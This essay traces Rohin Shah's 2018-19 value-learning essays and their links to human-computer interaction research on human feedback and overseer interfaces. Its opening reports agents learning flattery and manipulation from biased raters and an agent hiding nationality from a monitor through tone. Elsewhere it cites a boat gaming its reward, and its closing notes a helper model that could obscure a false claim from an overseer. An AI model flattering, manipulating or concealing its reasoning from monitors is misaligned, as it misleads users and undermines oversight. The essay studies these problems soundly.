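Errors that raters share are more dangerous than random ones. Suppose raters overvalue flattery by 0.2. A flattering answer that deserves 0.6 then gets 0.8 and beats an honest answer that deserves 0.7. Collecting a million ratings instead of ten averages out careless clicks but leaves this bias intact, so the agent only learns to flatter more reliably. The persuasive wrong answers and the manipulative replies were failures of this kind. They were not halfhearted, and the person giving approval could not easily recognize them.

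People are also more likely to notice a fault that affects many users. GPT‑4o's flattery was obvious enough that OpenAI started withdrawing the update within days. If a model manipulates one user in fifty, the problem could go unnoticed for much longer, especially if the other users are satisfied.

An agent can hide its reasoning even if it has never been punished for stating it openly. In one run of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor's score, so that the ordinary agent earned a reward for mentioning nationality openly. It still conveyed nationality through its tone. They suspected that the model had been reluctant to mention nationality even before this training began.

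## What the essays of 2018–19 took and what they left aside

Shah's 2025 paper on MONA draws on several studies of human reward. His earlier series, *Value Learning*, draws on much less of that research, mainly in three essays toward the end: one on the human's side of the interaction, a list of research directions for narrow value learning, and the conclusion of 3 February 2019.

### What a reward function tells the machine

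In the popular story of the paperclip maximizer, someone rewards a machine for making paperclips, and it turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Shah suspected that the story originally had a different point, but he used it to show that a reward function is a kind of feedback, which a machine can misinterpret. The machine in the story treats the function as a full description of good behavior in every possible environment. The person who wrote the function can't have meant that, because nobody who writes a reward function has thought about every possible environment.

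Shah took a better way to interpret reward functions from inverse reward design, a method that Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and others had published in 2017. The machine assumes only that the designer's reward function produced good behavior where she tested it. Shah's example was a program that OpenAI had trained on a racing game in which boats score points by hitting targets. The program found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing, and it circled there instead of finishing the race.

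Inverse reward design treats what the designer wrote as evidence of what she wants. If she really wants *r*, the machine assumes that

probability that she writes *w* ∝ exp(β × V)

Here V is the value, measured by *r*, of the behavior that *w* produces in the training environment. β measures how reliably she picks a good function, and ∝ means "is proportional to".

Suppose the training course has no lagoon, and the designer writes "maximize score". On this course a boat that chases points also wins, so its behavior is worth 10 to her whether she wants points or a win. She might instead want the boat to keep clear of other boats. Chasing points would then be worth only 2 to her, and she could have had 10 by writing "keep clear". Keeping clear is likewise worth only 2 to a designer who wants points or a win. With β = 1, a designer who wants points or a win writes "maximize score" about half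 the time, and one who wants the boat to keep clear writes it about once in 3,000 times. If the boat initially gave the three goals equal probability, it should now give points and winning about 50% each and keeping clear almost none.

Then the boat comes to a course with a lagoon, where the two remaining possibilities recommend different things. The following values are invented:

| | She wants points | She wants to win |
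|---|---|---|
| Circle in the lagoon | 30 | 0 |
| Race to the finish | 8 | 10 |

Circling is worth 15 on average and racing 9, so a boat that chose by the average would circle. The 2017 paper used risk-averse planning, which chooses the option with the best worst case. The worst case is 0 for circling and 8 for racing, so the boat races.

Shah pointed out that the boat could also ask the designer. An answer would let it collect either 30 or 10, an average of 20, so asking is better than racing unless the burden on the designer is greater than 11. LookOut would have made that comparison before asking the user anything.

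How well this caution works depends on the boat's list of possible meanings. If the designer cares about swimmers in the lagoon but the list contains only points and winning, the worst case the boat considers will not include harm to the swimmers. This resembles Carey's objection to relying on a robot's uncertainty. If the list is very long, almost any action looks terrible under some possible meaning, and the boat may never leave the dock.

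### Some assumption is unavoidable

Other kinds of feedback need interpreting too. In inverse reinforcement learning, the usual assumption is Boltzmann rationality, which means that people are more likely to take better actions and that their mistakes are random. The formula has the same form as the one above and the one Christiano and colleagues used to predict which of two clips a person would prefer.

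People's mistakes are often not random. If someone forgets a soaking pan every week, a program that allows for random mistakes can still conclude that she likes dirty pans.

Watching her for longer cannot settle the matter either. Shah told Perry about an impossibility theorem, which he illustrated with a choice between an apple and an orange. If he takes the apple, he may like apples and be good at getting what he likes, or he may like oranges and have a bias that always makes him choose the opposite of what he wants. Both explanations fit everything he will ever do, and only an assumption about how people choose can rule one out. In the conclusion to his series, Shah turned this into a question about what the system in any alignment proposal assumes about the feedback it gets.

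In his list of research directions, he answers the question for several methods. There he cites COACH for the observation that people who are asked for a reward signal instead critique the agent's current behavior, which doesn't give the agent a signal it can maximize. This is where the essays draw most clearly on the experiments with virtual dogs.

Shah thought some systems might not need an explicit assumption. In Christiano's iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question by dividing it among AI assistants, and the next AI learns to imitate the whole team. In debate, two AI systems argue and a human judge picks the winner. Systems trained either way learn from human reasoning, so Shah expected them to pick up the way people interpret each other's words. But the judge of a debate still has to choose the side that gave the most true and useful information, because debaters trained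 on votes for wit will become wittier.

### Training the person

Most of the research Shah listed adapts the machine to people, but he thought that adapting people to the machine could also help. He called the way a person arrives at her feedback the "human policy", and observed that the field already trains AI researchers in this way, since they learn to write reward functions that produce the right behavior.

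What a person should learn depends on the method. Under inverse reward design, she has to test her reward function thoroughly in the training environment but can worry less about other environments. Under ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, she should demonstrate the task as well as she can. In the cooperative version, as in the example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, she may do better to make one paperclip and one staple, because that teaches the robot more.

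Shah also wanted overseers to give more careful answers than they naturally would. If they think hard about consequences, avoid risks and keep their options open, an AI that learns from them may do the same. He hoped they would need to be this careful only until the AI had learned the relevant concepts.

Here he mentioned human-computer interaction for the first time, in an aside. He found the problem "very reminiscent" of that field, and suggested seeing it as one of giving people better and easier tools for controlling an AI. People had begun with direct programming, moved on to reward functions, and were now trying comparisons, rankings and demonstrations. He returned to the subject in the conclusion, where he compared overseers to the operators of computer systems and expected overseers' training to benefit from insights from the field. He named no study in either place.

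The experiments with virtual dogs show how hard it might be to train people to give suitable feedback, since only one of the trainers in the study by Ho and colleagues gave feedback suited to a dog that maximizes reward. To get such a dog to the door quickly, the trainer should penalize it slightly for every step, including the correct ones. A course could teach people to do this. A designer could instead choose an algorithm that treats praise as a comment on the dog's behavior rather than as a reward to maximize, as MacGlashan and colleagues did, and let people go on praising. Fails and Olsen made a similar choice when they accepted a less accurate classifier because it suited the way designers worked.

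### What Shah credited to Christiano

Shah did not mention approval-directed agents in the body of *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, although they are an obvious example of what its title describes. They did come up in the comments on his previous essay, which considers whether people will build goal-directed agents. Wei Dai remarked that Shah's argument reminded him of approval-directed agents, and Shah replied that the idea had been "a big influence on the views that caused me to write this post".

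This is direct testimony about Shah's search for alternatives to goal-directed AI, but not about his argument for continuing feedback. The Alignment Forum republished Christiano's 2014 essay in November 2018, about six weeks before Shah posted *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* on 7 January 2019. But the essay had been public for four years, so Shah could easily have read it earlier. He told Perry that when he came into the field, 15 or 16 months before their conversation, he wanted to infer the correct utility function and optimize it. He said it took him a while to see corrigibility as something to aim for.

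Dai also asked whether an approval-directed agent is just an imitator of humans. Shah thought the two were very similar and described approval-direction as imitating "a particular weird kind of human" who deliberates before every action. Dai came to think that approval-direction was a lot riskier than imitation. An imitator asked to make dinner cooks something Hugh might have cooked. Arthur instead searches all the dinners it can think of for the one with the highest predicted rating, which is the kind of wide search Carey worried about.

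One advantage of the search is that it may find a dish Hugh would love but would never have thought of. Dai found an old comment in which Christiano gave a different reason to use approval. Imitating how a person does a task may be harder than doing the task another way. A one-armed robot can't copy Hugh's movements, but it can still make a dinner he approves of.

Another exchange in that discussion connects the influence of Christiano's agent to the need for feedback. Shah had said that an assistant which pursues X because he does, and switches to Y when he does, is really directed at whatever goal he has, not at X, and so has less reason to seek power or protect itself. A reader asked what would make the assistant switch, since a network that learned by imitating someone pursuing X would probably go on pursuing X after she changed her mind. Shah agreed, and said he had been imagining a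 system that includes the training process and keeps learning. His example of a safer agent therefore depends on continuing feedback, without which the assistant may be left with a goal of its own.

Most of the other work on feedback that Shah cites came from his own research circle. At Berkeley he worked with Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, who all co-wrote the paper on inverse reward design. He calls active learning far too large a field to summarize and links to *Active Inverse Reward Design*, which he helped write.

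### Six lessons

None of the three late essays names Horvitz, Crayons, TAMER or *Power to the People*. Neither do *Human-AI Interaction*, *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* or *What is narrow value learning?*, the January 2019 essay in which Shah defined his terms. The table compares these six essays with the lessons of the earlier work.

| Lesson | Earlier work | In Shah's essays | Relation |
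|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback must continue | Christiano and colleagues on Pong; counterfactual oversight | Main argument of *Human-AI Interaction*; repeated in the conclusion | Apparently independent |
| Feedback needs interpreting | MacGlashan and colleagues; inverse reward design | Essay on the human's side; research list; conclusion | Borrowed |
| Goals form during use | Fiebrink and colleagues; Kulesza and colleagues | *Human-AI Interaction*; research list | Apparently independent |
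| Questions cost attention | Horvitz; Cakmak and colleagues | Research list names active learning, but not the burden on people | Missing |
| Users must see what was learned | Fails and Olsen; Kulesza and colleagues | Only as advice to test a reward function before use | Mostly missing |
| Test the interface on people | Horvitz and colleagues; Cakmak and colleagues | Two general mentions of human-computer interaction | Missing |

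"Apparently independent" means that Shah gave his own reasons and cited nobody for the lesson. He based his case for continuing feedback on control theory. He had read enough of Christiano's work that he may have known about counterfactual oversight, but his argument does not rely on it.

Shah's account of changing goals started from distributional shift, the machine-learning term for a model being given data unlike the data it was trained on. He suggested to Perry that people face the same problem, because their values developed in the present environment and may give poor guidance in a very different one. For example, if people could run copies of themselves as software, someone could make a million copies and decide an election under the rule of one vote per person. Few people have had any reason to work out what they think about that. Shah advised letting people live in the new situation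 and find out what they value there, instead of extrapolating from what they value now.

The students who used the Wekinator found out what they wanted in much the same way, by playing what they had built. Their experience would have strengthened Shah's case. Shah was thinking about new technologies and long periods, and a reader who doubts that minds will ever run as software can dismiss his example. The experts who sorted web pages changed many of their labels within weeks, without any new technology. If goals shift that fast in a dull task, a system may need fresh feedback within its first month.

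Earlier work could also have helped with one of Shah's favorite ideas, a system that would detect conflicting evidence about what a user wants, show her the conflict and trust her answer. People reveal what they want through what they do, what they say, the reward functions they write and even the state of their surroundings. An unbroken vase on a narrow shelf suggests that people in the house have been taking care not to knock it over. These sources will sometimes conflict, as when a family says it wants quiet after eight and then runs the vacuum cleaner at nine.

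He added that this would not scale to superintelligent AI, because some contradictions would be too difficult for people to resolve correctly. The interface studies suggest that problems could arise much sooner. A robot that reported every conflict would be as annoying as the one that asked Cakmak's participants a question at every turn. People might also change their answers later. A robot could borrow from structured labeling and group the family's rulings on noise so that they would be easy to revise.

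### Were the omissions reasonable?

Shah said he left so much out because narrow value learning was a huge field, in which many people already worked under other names, and he could not do it justice. Much of that work improves a current algorithm by building in knowledge of one domain, or assumes that somebody has chosen the relevant features by hand. He did not expect either kind to help with much more powerful systems. Crayons, with its 175 features for pixels, is a fair example of this work.

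He was interested in how to turn narrow learners into an AI that stays open to correction, and as far as he could tell, nobody outside the AI safety community worked on that. Research on interfaces mostly supports his view, since nothing would have led its tools to resist correction.

This is a good reason to leave out the algorithms, but a weaker one to leave out what the researchers learned about people, which doesn't depend on whether a system works from pixels. Someone who stops thinking because a robot asks too many questions will probably do the same when a much more capable system asks too many.

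Shah also relied on users who can judge results. In *What is narrow value learning?* he observed that a system trained on a supervisor's preferences can outperform her, because she can often evaluate behavior she could not perform. The designers who used Crayons were in the same position. If the interface studies are irrelevant to advanced AI because they depend on capable judges, then much of narrow value learning is irrelevant too.

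Shah's preferred strategy, training an AI directly to be corrigible, depends on people even more. He was slightly more optimistic about it than about assembling an aligned system from narrow value learning. When a reader asked what direct training would involve, he said one way was to have the AI imitate a human overseer who had been trained to behave corrigibly. The AI would then learn the overseer's lapses when tired as well as the behavior she had been trained in. Shah's plan therefore needed evidence about how people behave after hours of supervising a machine, and he was right to suggest looking for it in human-computer interaction.

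Shi (2026), in *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*, complains that alignment researchers often treat the interface through which people give feedback as an implementation detail. Shi compares six interfaces, three from well-known alignment projects and three that add visual displays. The three from alignment projects give users nothing to explore. In the 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues, for example, the person saw two clips and pressed one of four keys.

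But a plain interface may result from careful design, and people had compared those clips more consistently than they scored them. Shi also describes how OpenAI's researchers adapted the interface and the training for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They asked people to rank between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 comparisons, far more than a person could make separately in the same time. These comparisons overlap so much that the researchers had to train on each ranking as a single unit to keep the model from overfitting, which means learning accidental features of its examples. The complaint applies more fairly to Shah's essays, which recommend better tools for overseers without discussing how to design or test them.

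### Studying the overseer

The two fields have had more contact since Shah's conclusion. Later in February 2019, Irving and Askell of OpenAI argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that researchers who want to train AI on human judgments must study how people judge. They proposed debate experiments in which people would play the parts of the AI systems, so that researchers could find out whether human judges pick the honest side before anyone has built a machine that argues well. The Lumière team had used the same method when it put experts in another room in place of its software. Irving and Askell only proposed these experiments, but they made testing on people part of the alignment agenda.

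In the same year, Amershi, Weld and colleagues at Microsoft published *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*. Amershi had been the lead author of *Power to the People*, and Horvitz was a co-author of the new paper. Its 18 guidelines include choosing the right time to act and making it easy to correct the system. The researchers had 49 designers check the guidelines against 20 popular products, to test whether designers could understand and apply them. They did not test whether the guidelines help someone oversee a system more capable than she is.

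Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, co-wrote both the dog-training paper by Ho and colleagues and the COACH paper. In 2021 he brought the study of human trainers to Shah's old research center, the Center for Human-Compatible AI. In a seminar there, he compared ways of getting machines to do what people want, starting with direct programming and moving on to rewards, demonstrations and feedback given by a person. Shah had put programming, reward functions and demonstrations in much the same order in his 2019 aside. Anyone who knew the field might have done so, and there is no sign that either man took the order from the other.

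Littman's talk drew on experiments with people. In one, participants without programming experience wrote simple "if this, then that" rules. Most had trouble distinguishing a dog going outside while it is raining from rain starting while the dog is outside. The trigger is the dog's movement in the first case and the weather in the second, so a rule with the wrong trigger will miss cases it was meant to catch.

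He also pointed out that rewards and demonstrations can't state a rule directly, as language can. A driving instructor can tell a student to stop at red lights. A car trained by penalties for running them might learn to stop, or it might learn to take a long detour around every traffic light. Shah had listed ordinary language as a promising source of information about preferences, but noted that little work had used it because it was hard to handle.

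One alignment researcher in the audience accepted all this but objected to the assumption that people begin with a fixed intention and need only communicate it. He imagined building a wind monitor for paragliders. The prototype falls over, so he strengthens the frame. Then he learns that paragliders want to know how much the wind varies, and later he realizes that he wants a hobby, not a company. He argued that it would be a stretch to say he had wanted this all along. He had seen similar changes at companies where he worked. His experience as an engineer led him to the same lesson that Fiebrink and colleagues had drawn from observing musicians ten years before, though he added no measurements of his own.

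Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, built a framework around such changes. They reviewed more than 400 papers from machine learning, language processing and human-computer interaction, and argued that alignment should run in both directions. Besides fitting AI to people, researchers should study how people adapt to AI, which Shen and colleagues call "aligning humans with AI". Their definition includes helping people to think critically about AI and keep control of their own decisions, which is nearly the opposite of persuading them to want whatever the machine provides.

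The review is a survey with recommendations, based mainly on what other researchers have and have not studied. It found large gaps in research on long-term interaction. It also describes traditional alignment as a static, one-way process, which is unfair to Shah, who told Perry in 2018 that he wanted an AI that evolves with people over time and who proposed training the human as well as the machine. But the review is right that long-term interaction has been studied too little. Shah was thinking of centuries, while Cakmak's teachers worked with a robot for a session and Fiebrink's composers met for ten weeks.

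### Dividing the work of judging

By the end of 2024 Shah was working on the overseer's side of the problem himself. He co-wrote *Human-AI Complementarity* (Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, 2024), a post that led to a longer paper in 2025. The post starts from the premise that human oversight is critical for keeping AI safe, and argues that people will probably have to keep providing input because human values continue to evolve. This restates the 2019 argument in terms of who judges best. According to the post, human values define a "slice" of the data on which people are by definition more accurate than any AI.

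This is an attractive rule for dividing the work. In the case of the chemical plant, an AI could check the pressure calculations, and people could decide how much risk the neighbors should bear. But "by definition" is too strong. A person can't be wrong about the right answer if it is whatever she judges now, but she can be if it is what she would judge after thinking for a month. In that case, an AI that has watched her change her mind before might predict the answer better than she does. The experts who relabeled web pages disagreed with their own earlier labels, even though they were the authority on their categories both times.

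The two fields also still used different vocabularies. One reader of the post wanted more translation between the jargon of AI and that of human-computer interaction, and noticed that the post never used the phrase "active learning". Deciding which judgments to send to a person is close to the problem active learning has always studied.

Shi's paper, which cites this post on the limits of human attention, approaches the same problem through interface design. In its framework, the system selects some of the AI's behavior, turns it into a form people can take in, and displays it. The person then explores the display and gives feedback. Shi reports no new experiment but illustrates the framework with two interfaces Shi helped build.

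One is for comparing the movements of simulated robots. It arranges many clips in a circular chart, placing similar behavior close together, and lets the user compare whole groups. If she prefers one group of five clips to another group of five, she has in effect compared 25 pairs of clips at once. How much this helps depends on the grouping. If one clip in the better group shows the robot falling over, five of the 25 comparisons may be wrong, and the user will notice only if she looks inside the group.

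The other interface, DxHF, lets users compare two long chatbot answers. A second language model breaks each answer into claims. The interface links claims on the same subject, fades less relevant ones, and lets the user return to the full text. This could help with something like the chemical plant's drawings, which the overseer cannot take in as a whole but might be able to check one claim at a time. Interface researchers had rarely worked on such cases when Shah wrote his essays.

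It also gives the second model a good deal of influence over the verdict. Suppose an answer contains twenty claims and only one, about a relief valve, is false. If the model leaves that claim out or shows it faintly, the overseer may check the other nineteen carefully and still approve the plant.
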